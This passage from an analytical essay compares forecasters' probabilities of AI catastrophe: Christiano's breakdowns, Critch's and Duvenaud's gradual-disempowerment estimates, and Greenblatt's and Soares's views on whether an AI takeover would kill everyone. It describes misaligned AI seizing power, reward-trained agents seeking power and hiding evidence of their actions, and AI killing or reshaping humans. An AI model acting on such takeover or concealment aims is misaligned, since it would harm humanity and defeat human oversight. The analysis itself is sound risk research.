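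Another commenter gave 80% to 90% for irreversible damage within ten years of powerful AI, and was surprised by Christiano's 46%, having assumed he was closer to 20% than to 50%. The commenter gave no separate figure for deaths, so the excluded share is unknown. It would be 75% to 78% if the commenter shared Christiano's 20% for mass death, but only 13% to 22% if the commenter's figure were 70%.

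The same commenter asked what to call this risk, since most of the 46% is not "from AI" in Christiano's sense. AI takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points, and the other 24 come from things people do to themselves and each other while technology changes very quickly. Someone suggested calling it existential risk driven by explosive technological growth. The name matters when people compare estimates, because if asked about catastrophe "from AI", Christiano might have answered 22% and someone with identical expectations might have answered 46%.

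A commenter gave a third set of numbers, with p(doom) at about 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%. That suggests an excluded share of 83% (1 − 10/60), but the 60% has no end date. If the commenter also expected a 20% chance of extinction after 2050, the true share would be 50% (1 − 30/60).

The commenter offered these figures in reply to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who had put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Buterin's excluded share is therefore at most 25% (1 − 9/12), and lower if extinction could also come later. The commenter thought Buterin was far too confident that doom would mean early extinction, and cited Christiano's figures as evidence. Under those figures, everyone dies within ten years of powerful AI in at most 43% of doom (20/46). The commenter guessed that the real proportion was below 30%,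 since "most humans" need not mean all of them. That would put Christiano's excluded share for extinction above 70%. The dates don't quite match here either. If powerful AI arrived in 2045, an extinction nine years later would fall within Christiano's period but after Buterin's.

| Person | Broad estimate | Narrow estimate | Excluded share | Periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 46%, irreversible damage | 20%, most people die | 57% | Nearly the same |
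| Commenter with a rough split | 31%, doom | 15–20%, everyone dies | 35–52% | Not stated |
| Commenter who was surprised by the 46% | 80–90%, irreversible damage | None | Unknown | – |
| Commenter who replied to Buterin | 60%, doom | 10%, extinction by 2050 | At most 83% | Different |
| Buterin | 12%, doom | At least 9%, extinction by 2050 | At most 25% | Different |

Christiano and the commenter with the rough split probably have the most similar numbers in the table, and even their shares differ by 5 to 22 percentage points. Buterin's total is much lower than that of the commenter who replied to him, but their estimates of extinction by 2050 are almost the same. They disagree either about outcomes other than extinction or about what happens after 2050.

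One reader thought doom at least 95% likely if the measures people took against it were ineffective. Christiano's figures already allowed for realistic efforts. He put the chance that AI built by humans would take over at 15%, or about 50% if no one tried to avoid takeover, and said he had "very little idea" how real a problem takeover would be. He suggested doubling his takeover probabilities for someone sure that the problem was real and hard to fix. If the other parts stayed the same, this would raise the total from 46% to 68% and the chance of most people dying from 20% to 31%, but lower the excluded share only from 57% to 54%.

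### A much lower estimate

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill every human being. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejected that near-certainty in a long review and put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. The figure is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed:

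- People build superintelligent AI agents: 90%.
- Ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned: 30%.
- More sophisticated alignment methods fail too: 30%.
- No near miss frightens people into shutting the AI down: 40%.
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone: 80%.

Putting each of the three middle steps at 50% would raise the result from 2.6% to 9%. The reviewer accepted that 2.6% might be too low and did not find a p(doom) near 30% "totally insane", but thought that so many uncertain steps ruled out near-certainty of doom. Even a 90% probability at each of the five steps would give only 59% overall.

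The reviewer gave about an 8% chance that AI would be used in some other way to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future. If this doesn't overlap with the reviewer's estimate for misaligned AI, the total is 10.6%. Misaligned AI accounts for about a quarter of that, while takeover accounts for almost half of the total in Christiano's breakdown. The reviewer is much less worried than Christiano overall, but expects a larger share of the danger to come from what people do with AI.

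The excluded share can't be calculated from the 2.6% and the 8%, because neither figure separates death from disempowerment. The reviewer described the 2.6% in one place as a credence in extinction from misalignment, and in another as the chance that AI kills everyone or leaves the world "no longer in humanity's hands". The excluded share would be 75% if the 2.6% were all extinction and the 8% all disempowerment, and 25% if the reverse were true. A total that counted all lost potential would be higher than 10.6%, because it would include futures that fall short of what they could have been. The reviewer thought these futures, rather than extinction, would account for most of the lost value, but gave no probability for them.

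One reader of the review said its author was more optimistic than the average expert, and another replied that 2.6% was pretty close to the 5% median among AI researchers. But the 5% comes from an AI Impacts survey question about all the ways AI advances might cause extinction or severe disempowerment, so it is better compared with the reviewer's overall 10.6%, which is about twice as high. The survey's question about an inability to control AI had a median of 10%, about four times the reviewer's 2.6%. By these comparisons, the reviewer is more optimistic than the median researcher about misaligned AI but more pessimistic about AI as a whole, though the survey questions had no time limit and the 8% covers only the near future.

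### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Christiano does not seem to have published a new version of the full breakdown, but he has given several new estimates of takeover. Before 2023 he put the risk of losing control at around 20%, with extinction somewhat less likely, and after publishing the breakdown he still guessed 10% to 20% for an irreversible loss of control of AI systems. Unlike the new estimates, these figures had no calendar date attached.

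In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (September 2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He feared that AI might soon automate AI research completely. Algorithms could then improve more in six months than they had in nearly a decade before. Companies also train their AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide evidence of their actions.

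Two months later, in a podcast interview on 16 November, he gave a higher one-year figure. He described the risk of an AI takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and as significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). The interviewer's introduction in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) gives his estimate as a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

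Christiano had used a broader description in a lecture in Toronto the week before. He put the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage, according to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. Including collateral damage may explain why this is twice the 10% for takeover, or he may have given different numbers on different days. Like the survey questions about extinction or disempowerment, the 20% covers both people dying and people living under AI control, so it excludes neither outcome.

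In the same lecture he compared the risk of takeover on the fastest possible path to a coin flip. Wilkins presents this as a risk for "the next year or so", but EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) says the period is three years and stresses that the figure assumes AI companies take no proactive steps. Three years fits better with his 10% estimate for one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases the estimate as a 50% chance that "things end disastrously", which could easily include outcomes other than takeover.

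The coin flip is close to Christiano's 2023 estimate of about 50% for takeover by human-built AI if nobody tried to prevent it. His view of a reckless path may therefore have changed less than his view of how soon it could lead to disaster. But his estimate with realistic precautions seems to have risen. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, a 10% chance of takeover and a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence imply about a 30% chance of takeover within the year given superintelligence. In his 2023 list, he gave 22% for takeover at any time.

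All the new numbers cover periods of one to three years, which leave almost no time for slow erosion. They update part of the 22 points for takeover but not the 15 points for other damage. The only newer evidence on deaths is indirect. Christiano told the Toronto audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. For an AI accident to be a more likely cause of death than cancer, its probability would have to be about 20%, since cancer would then account for a quarter of the remaining 80%. Taken literally, the remark implies a risk nearly twice the 11% he gave in 2023 for most people dying in a takeover, though one sentence in a lecture is weak evidence that he revised his estimate.

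## Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud on slow loss of control

Unlike Christiano, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave separate probabilities for sudden and slow catastrophes, all of which end in extinction. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a single total that covers both speeds and includes catastrophes that some people survive. His total falls by about nine tenths for anyone who would be happy with the machines that replace humanity.

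### Critch's 85%

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) put the chance that humanity survives the development of AI at about 15%. He thought AGI would most likely arrive before the end of 2029, and that people could lose everything either during its arrival or in the years afterwards.

| Outcome | Probability | When extinction becomes inevitable | When the last people die |
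|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | Before 2030 for 28 of the 35 points | Before 2040 for those 28 points |
| People keep control at first, then gradually cede the Earth to AGI | 50% | 2030 to 2040 for 40 of the 50 points | 2040 to 2050 for those 40 points |
| Humanity survives | 15% | – | – |

Critch could add the 35% and the 50% because they don't overlap. He replied to a reader that the 35% includes any extinction that follows a loss of control over an early system, even if the machines then kill people by taking over the economy. The 50% covers extinction only in worlds that avoid such an event, and it means that about three quarters of those worlds end in extinction. The periods in the table account for 68 of the 85 points, but in the same reply Critch gave the full 85% as the chance that everyone is dead by about 2050.

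All 85 points in Critch's estimate are for extinction, so counting only extinction excludes none of them. A slow loss of control accounts for 50 of those points, or 59%. Someone who assumed that slow erosion leaves survivors would wrongly subtract those 50 points when counting only extinction.

The tournament's questions about deaths would also have captured this kind of slow erosion. A forecaster with Critch's expectations should have given at least 85% for both AI extinction and AI catastrophe by 2100. That is only because Critch's slow path takes one or two decades, whereas other accounts of slow erosion allow for a century or more.

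Critch's total could be higher under potential-based counting, because humanity could survive without flourishing. One reader suspected that even if Critch's plans worked, people would get no more than the Earth "as a retirement home" while machines took everything else. If all the surviving futures were like that and counted as a drastic loss, the broad total would be 100% and the excluded share would reach its maximum of 15%.

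### An economy that no longer needs people

Critch calls his slow path "industrial dehumanization". It can begin with AI systems that do exactly what their owners tell them. Companies use these systems to automate mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. Critch calls these industries, which build machines and keep them running, the machine economy. Mines supply the factories that make mining equipment, and power stations supply both. Once machines do the work at every stage, the machine economy can maintain itself and grow without human workers or customers.

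Critch defines the human economy as the industries that serve people but not machines, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. A hospital staffed entirely by AI would still belong to the human economy because it serves people. Critch expects competition to shift activity towards the machine economy until the human economy withers.

Critch expects the economy to kill people once it can do without them, though this doesn't necessarily follow. His reason is that he thinks 1% to 10% of people will tolerate the change and become steadily more powerful from it, until they too are dead. He calls their attitude successionism, the acceptance of machines as a species that replaces humanity within our lifetimes. He lists several ways people arrive at it. Some care only about their own goals or their group's, as tobacco companies do when they profit from making others ill. Some can't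 see past a short-term aim. Some think humanity deserves punishment for what it has done to the environment or to other species. Others would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, for an AI they have fallen in love with, or for AI systems they regard as humanity's children. These people could build the same machines without agreeing on their reasons or even stating them.

Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. He says many have told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. These conversations are a reason to take the attitude seriously among developers, who have unusual influence over AI, but they are much weaker evidence about mine owners, generals or shareholders. People who say such things in conversation also might not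 act on them.

In the last step, people die from pollution, the depletion of resources, armed conflict or a combination of these. Critch doesn't estimate how likely each is, and he says little about why the last survivors would die within ten or twenty years. This is the weakest part of the account. Several teams in the 2022 tournament doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down people in remote places, but that argument is weaker here, because machines that poison the air or use up the water would kill people without looking for them. Doing that to the whole planet by 2050 would still take an enormous amount of industry. A war could kill people faster, in which case a slow loss of control would end in a sudden catastrophe.

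Critch thinks each of his two risks needs its own remedy. A ban on fully automated AI research would reduce the 35% risk, as would progress in making AI systems obedient. Obedience would do little to reduce the 50% risk, because the AI systems would be obeying successionists. To reduce that risk, Critch wants industries that serve people to become rich and influential enough to lobby for humanity against the machine economy. He chose health care and co-founded a company that uses AI to help patients research their conditions and prepare for appointments. A reader asked how people could keep such influence without any economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that they would have to keep some power throughout. He gave them about a 15% chance of doing so.

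### Duvenaud's 70% to 80%

Duvenaud gave his estimate in the same 80,000 Hours interview where he discussed the planned Gradual Disempowerment Index. The interview came out in January 2026 but was recorded on 21 August 2025, according to a summary by its host, Rob Wiblin. Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of a bad outcome between acute and gradual disempowerment.

Duvenaud defined doom as the destruction, by 2100, of almost everything he values. People might not literally be dead, but might have had to accept being turned into poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. He put the probability of doom at 70% to 80%, reasoning that every other group of beings has died out or evolved into something unrecognisable, and that avoiding doom would mean escaping that fate. He didn't say how much of the probability was for acute doom and how much was for gradual doom.

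Four months earlier he had given a slightly higher figure, according to Doom Debates' *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025). His five co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan and David Krueger) don't seem to have published estimates that separate slow from sudden catastrophe. Duvenaud has given a total, but no probability for the slow scenario the paper named.

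Duvenaud considers it most likely that gradual disempowerment gets partway along, and then either people fail to align an AI system or something takes over much faster. In his view, the early stage makes the later one easier. Today, someone who declares themselves president on the radio has to persuade many soldiers, and anyone can phone a soldier to check. If robots do the fighting, a few people with administrator access could take over without persuading anybody.

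This most likely future is a sudden takeover if classified by how control is finally lost, but a slow erosion if classified by what made the takeover possible. Respondents to the 2020 scenario survey had the same difficulty classifying Christiano's "bang". If 40 of Duvenaud's 75 points belonged to such mixed futures, 20 to slow erosion alone and 15 to sudden takeover alone, the slow share would be 27% with the mixed futures counted as sudden and 80% with them counted as slow. Duvenaud might have been unable to give a useful split without first deciding how to classify the future he thinks most likely.

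Duvenaud expects the slow path, if no takeover interrupts it, to be pleasant for a long time. Goods and services become cheap, and people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. The danger comes when land, energy or another basic resource becomes scarce. A family living on an acre of land may then look "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of digital beings who seem more deserving. Property taxes already push older people out of houses larger than they need, and a similar tax could push the last humans off their land.

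This leaves much more room than Critch's timetable for people to live comfortably, but without control, for decades. Duvenaud gave no probability for that outcome either, so his excluded share could be any size. His example of doom without literal death is also hard to classify, because a population that exists only as files nobody opens is arguably extinct.

Part of Duvenaud's total comes from what he expects governments to do. He thinks they will fight over the written principles that companies train AI systems to follow, and will end up with obedient AI while everyone else gets restricted versions that won't help people organise against the state. When Wiblin asked if society would handle this reasonably well, Duvenaud said "Not really" and that this was probably why his p(doom) was so high. His estimate would fall substantially if there were a way to give everyone AI that serves its user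 but can't help with terrorism.

### The same forecast with different values

Wiblin then asked how much lower the estimate would be if Duvenaud thought well of a dynamic future full of intelligent beings whose activities he doesn't find beautiful today. Duvenaud said 5% or 10%. The remaining risk was that one stable power takes over everything and locks in mostly wrong values.

Between 60 and 75 percentage points of his estimate therefore depend on his opinion of the machines. That is 86% of the total if it falls from 70% to 10%, and 94% if it falls from 80% to 5%. In either case, he expects something more competitive to replace people. He counts this as doom because he expects the replacements to care about growth and little else, and because the death of his family and most other people would be almost enough to make it doom regardless of what came next.

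Forecasters who define catastrophe as lost potential can't give a probability until they decide what is worth having. Two people could use the definition correctly, agree about every event up to 2100, and still report 75% and 7%. Bostrom's definition doesn't resolve this, since machines that people built would presumably count as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Duvenaud's two answers show how much an estimate can depend on the hidden value judgements that Cremer and Kemp objected to.

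Counting only extinction avoids this problem. A successionist and an opponent of successionism can both accept Critch's 85%, although only the opponent would call it a risk.

Counting only extinction can give a higher number than the potential-based total if the forecaster likes the machines. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a competitive machine civilisation replaces people entirely, a 20% chance that it leaves some alive without power, and a 7% chance that a single bad regime rules over survivors forever. If the forecaster dislikes the machine civilisation, the potential-based total is 77%, and counting only extinction excludes 35% of it (1 − 50/77). If the forecaster likes it, the potential-based total is 7%, but the probability of extinction is still 50%. The excluded share then has no meaning, because the potential-based total leaves out most extinctions.

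One reason Duvenaud gave for holding on to human values is that people who stay in charge can still create a machine civilisation if they later decide it would be wonderful. If they lose control first, they can only hope that what follows is good. He expects even a good future to leave most decisions to AI, provided that people would approve of the results if asked.

One common counterargument is that people a thousand years ago would have been wrong to fix their values forever, so people today would be too. Duvenaud considers this an illusion, because anyone who measures moral progress by closeness to present values will see the past as worse the further back they look, and by that measure the future will get worse too. Wiblin pointed out that this assumes there are no objective moral facts. If there are, morality could resemble science, where fixing everyone's beliefs in the year 1000 would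 have preserved errors. Duvenaud replied that the conclusion would be the same, because competition selects for growth, not for moral truth.

Wiblin also raised the possibility that AI systems will have preferences and well-being, which people might ignore forever. Someone who feared this most might want machines to take control. Duvenaud thought it would be a lucky coincidence if giving up control were the morally best choice. Human societies have kept slaves, and a machine civilisation could likewise mistreat weaker machines.

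He was less sure about his own values than these replies suggest. He said he was morally confused and that, with more reflection, he might become comfortable with self-replicating probes spreading happily through the universe. That change could lower his p(doom) by more than 60 points, even if he learned nothing new about AI.

Duvenaud's belief that competition will win is also tentative. He argued that empires have tried and failed to make their values permanent, and that even a human body, which can police every one of its cells, gets cancer. Wiblin's intuition was that either one group would take over completely or the strongest powers would agree to divide up space, since small independent groups have merged into fewer and larger ones over history. Duvenaud called the question wide open and said nobody should take his answer very seriously. A lasting agreement could lower his 70–80% estimate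 if it protected people. But if a single power is more likely than he thinks, his 5% or 10% estimate is too low.

### Why people might not prevent it

Most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. One of Critch's readers concluded that the real difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on which policies would stop it. AI could help with both, and if control were lost slowly, people would have years to use it.

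Critch only partly answers this in his post, by assuming that successionists gain power as the machine economy grows. By a rough calculation, if successionists start with 10% of all wealth, theirs must grow about 25% faster than everyone else's each year to reach half of the total within ten years. If they start with 1%, it must grow about 58% faster. Such gaps aren't impossible in an economy that AI is transforming, and successionists might not need half of everything. But with a gap of a few per cent a year, they would need many decades to reach half, and Critch expects extinction to become inevitable between 2030 and 2040.

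Duvenaud replies that humanity could lose control even without successionists, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as happened before the First World War. A government may also have restricted the AI systems they rely on for advice. He still regards loyal AI advisers as the best reason for hope. He thinks AI should eventually make agreements much easier to reach and enforce, but people's influence will be shrinking in the meantime, so the outcome depends on whether the agreements come soon enough to include them.

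Ownership could protect people too, because if humans own all the AI systems, the profits should make them richer than ever. Duvenaud compared these owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but largely missed out on the new wealth. As he understood it, the aristocrats ended up only slightly poorer in absolute terms, so the comparison supports a loss of relative influence much better than destitution or death. He conceded that he had no decisive argument against the possibility that people would collect a small income forever.

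Wiblin added that the Earth is a tiny part of the resources in space, so machines could leave it to people while giving up very little. Duvenaud asked who would commit to that. A unified government might protect a forest full of monkeys beside a growing city, but if the city grows one house at a time, whoever lives next to the last trees has a reason to cut them down. The danger he describes therefore depends on there being no strong global authority, and his argument seems more persuasive for the distant future than for 2050.

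A reader made a different criticism, telling Critch that any technology capable of causing extinction within a decade would make industrial dehumanization redundant, because something faster would kill people first. Even if people kept control of their AI, someone could use it to kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed about the next decade, and thought that if everyone were dead by 2035, the cause would most likely be a loss of control. His 50% mainly covers extinctions that finish in the 2040s. He didn't address quick disasters in which people still control their AI. His two categories have no obvious place for them, unless they count as the armed conflict at the end of the slow path.

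Mowshowitz takes a similar position in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks things could go wrong earlier, faster and more dramatically, especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligence fails, but that gradual disempowerment would still be a major problem if humanity survived those threats. Someone with this view can take gradual disempowerment very seriously and still assign it a small share of the total probability of catastrophe.

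The risk of an early loss of control depends on whether people can prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. One of Critch's readers agreed with him that a later "whimper" might account for as much risk as an early loss of control, partly because frightened people would probably prevent such an explosion. Another replied that people wouldn't be frightened enough, since the leaders of the major AI companies were trying to cause one. If the risk of an early loss of control were 70% instead of 35%, at most 30 percentage points would be left for slow erosion, however strong Critch's economic argument was.

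In the most recent objection, from August 2026, Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out organised opposition from people who aren't owners, developers or politicians. Jedlička cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 over the use of AI. Workers threatened by AI today are often highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did. People who depend on AI companies or become attached to AI companions could form a rival bloc. Countries would also respond differently, with the European Union perhaps cushioning job losses and China controlling deployment more tightly. That makes a uniform, worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely.

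Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could transform society before the technology arrives, and change or even prevent what people expected. He calls this a "social singularity". Critch seems to hope for something similar, since he asks readers to treat his 85% as a forecast they should try to change.

The criticism applies less well to Duvenaud's interview than to the paper he co-wrote, because in the interview he treats resistance as one of the causes of disempowerment. People without jobs would depend on the state for their income and have time to campaign for more. Duvenaud thinks governments would find this intolerable and restrict their freedom. He recalled the Canadian truckers who parked in the capital and honked for weeks to protest against a vaccine requirement. Protesters in an automated economy wouldn't have trucks to use in this way. Wiblin doubted that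 competition between countries would be fierce enough to force a government to crack down, particularly while its citizens still had wealth and an interest in defending their rights.

The historical evidence on resistance is inconclusive. Jedlička admits that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power for decades, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Earlier machines also left most people with work that others needed, so they could still strike. Resistance seems most likely to succeed early, while people still have that power. It would also have to succeed in most of the large economies, because a machine economy in one of them could still pollute the rest or defeat them in war.

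Jedlička gives no probabilities, but we can use Critch's to illustrate how resistance could change the forecast. If resistance prevented half of the slow extinctions, Critch's total probability of extinction would fall from 85% to 60%, and the slow share of that total from 59% to 42%. If resistance instead provoked a sudden seizure of power that killed everyone in those futures, the total would stay at 85% and the slow share would fall to 29%.

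## Whether people would survive an AI takeover

Estimates that count only extinction leave out part of the sudden-takeover risk as well as much of the slow risk, because AI systems that seize power might not kill everyone. Christiano, for example, expected most people to survive in half of the takeovers in his breakdown, at least for the first ten years. How much of the takeover risk remains depends on how likely a takeover is to cause extinction, and people who agree that takeover is likely can disagree widely about that.

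### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance of human extinction if AI takes over. He expected a takeover to kill about half of the people now alive, on average. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

He defined a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power. He excluded cases where they gain it by trading with people and mostly honor the deals. That leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, where companies and governments hand over work and decisions because they benefit from it. The 25% therefore applies mainly to seizures of power.

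Greenblatt thinks the largest cause of death would be industrial expansion. AI systems with full power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill everyone as a side effect of building on a huge scale. They might boil the oceans, or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. But they could spare people with very little sacrifice by moving everyone into shelters before the worst of the damage. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because distant galaxies are moving out of reach, a delay would leave less of the universe for an AI to settle, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use.

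A very slight wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough, and Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI systems would have one. They might care about people a little because of their training. They might also expect to gain from trade, for example with aliens they meet later who would value living humans. He includes "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. In a later comment, he guessed that about 60% of the motivation would come from trade and 40% from the AI's own preferences.

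He then gives a 20% chance that a slight wish would not be enough. An impatient AI might not accept even a month's delay. Several AI systems might be competing for resources, so that any that paused would lose. Or an AI might never act on such a minor aim, as people and organisations often fail to do. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He adds a little for the chance that the AI systems care about people much more than slightly, or don't want to expand rapidly at all. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

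The AI systems might also want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. Their training constantly involves humans, so the systems could develop strange preferences about people. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive at the time.

The last cause is the takeover itself. A weaker AI has more reason to kill, because it is less sure of winning or of keeping power afterwards. Failed attempts could also kill many people. The more rogue AI systems there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from starting a pandemic. But an AI that needs human allies for a while has a reason to avoid mass killing.

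| Cause | Deaths, given a takeover | Extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AI systems that want to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
| All causes | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

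If the three causes are independent, their extinction probabilities combine to about 22% (1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), close to Greenblatt's rounded 25%. In the 75% of takeovers that don't cause extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected share of people killed.

If every takeover is a catastrophe, counting only extinction leaves out 75% of the takeover risk and about half of the expected deaths. Such a count would exclude a takeover that killed 35% of humanity, which today is nearly three billion people.

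### What counts as death

Greenblatt defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He expected most of the deaths within a few years but thought full extinction might take considerably longer. His 25% therefore includes some extinctions that a forecast ending in 2100, or one with Christiano's ten-year limit, would not count.

His broad definition of death includes changing people into someone extremely different without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. The sponsor whom Bostrom's AI turns into a grinning idiot would count as dead. Scanning someone's brain and running it on a computer also counts as death, unless the person agrees or would accept it on reflection. People who knowingly choose to become something inhuman, or to die out, don't count towards extinction.

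Counting only biological death would put the probability below 25% and the excluded share above 75%, because futures in which altered people are still living would no longer count. The probability would rise and the excluded share would fall if everyone copied onto a computer were counted as dead, even those who agreed to it. Greenblatt said that treating all copying without informed consent as death would make little difference to his estimate.

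Collapse-based counting would exclude less than 75% if some survivors had lost their civilisation. People who spent the rest of history in shelters on a ruined planet might count as having lost theirs. But *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that chose to preserve humanity's future would have no reason to do it badly, within the resources it set aside. Those survivors would be materially secure, so only potential-based counting would include them. Greenblatt gave no probability for either kind of survival.

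His estimates have also changed. In a 2023 discussion he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI kills more than 99% of people and, if that happens, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. He later lowered the 50% to 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes he became more pessimistic again, putting the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at 35% and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If that 25% replaces the 15% in the table, the total for extinction rises to about 32% and the excluded share falls to 68%.

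### The case that nearly everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat their book's warning in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of its online supplement, but they don't say how likely people would be to survive a takeover. They explain in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* that they also dislike single p(doom) figures, because such a figure doesn't show how the speaker expects society to respond. But on their view, almost all of the takeover risk is a risk of extinction.

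Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, first considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and gives three reasons it would kill them. It could use the energy in living things. If it enclosed the sun to collect sunlight, the Earth would freeze. And people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them would be easier than guarding against a rival. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive at all to keep people alive would kill them, but he and Soares disagree about whether an AI would have such a motive.

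In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that cared slightly about people would have to care in exactly the right way, which is a narrow target. An AI with a weak preference for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous. Preferences also interfere with one another. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause animals agony, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly change them in ways it considered improvements.

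Soares doesn't count such an edited version of humanity as survival. Greenblatt wouldn't either if the changes were drastic and unwanted, so they disagree mostly about what AI systems would do and only partly about what counts as death. Greenblatt thinks respecting the wishes of existing beings is fairly natural, since humans do so to some extent although nobody designed them to. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that this generalises from a single example. The commenter added that if AI systems acquired such a preference so easily, alignment should be fairly easy too, because developers would only need to strengthen it.

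Another commenter argued that an AI that cares slightly about people wouldn't necessarily spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, and an AI might always have something it would rather do with a galaxy than save the Earth. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He said even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His reply clarifies the kind of caring his estimate requires but gives little reason to expect an AI to have it.

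The result is very sensitive to this step. One reader of the Redwood Research version put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. With 12.5% instead of Greenblatt's 85%, AI systems would have a slight wish, and it would be enough, in only 10% of takeovers (0.125 × 0.8). If everyone died in the other 90%, the excluded share would fall from 75% to 10% or less.

In a 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano thought an AI takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of causing billions of deaths. He knew of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care about humans at all. People willingly spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, or about $100 a year, on preserving the environment, or even on treating fictional characters well. He thought the most likely cause of extinction was a war between AI systems,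 in which one side could lose a large share of everything by delaying a few days. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

If Soares is right about the speed, one of Christiano's main reasons for expecting deaths becomes weaker. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made the related point that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival systems, and killing everyone would simplify its plans. An overwhelmingly powerful AI could leave people alone without much risk to itself. A very abrupt takeover might therefore be less deadly than a closely fought one, even though people often associate suddenness with extinction.

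Soares conceded that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against more exotic kinds of survival, such as life in an alien zoo or on a computer built from an asteroid. He had given them little thought because he thought they mattered little compared with the loss of nearly the whole universe. But whether people survive in these ways is decisive for a forecast that counts only extinction. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about distant galaxies, so nobody should tell them they will almost certainly die unless the evidence supports it. Soares replied that nearly all the futures he found plausible involved death in the ordinary sense.

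### Few deaths or extinction

In 2026 John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt that a superintelligence would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone. He argued that people would fight rather than wait passively while the oceans boiled, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also thought an AI was unlikely to care just enough about people to take power without killing them, but too little to mind killing billions of them afterwards.

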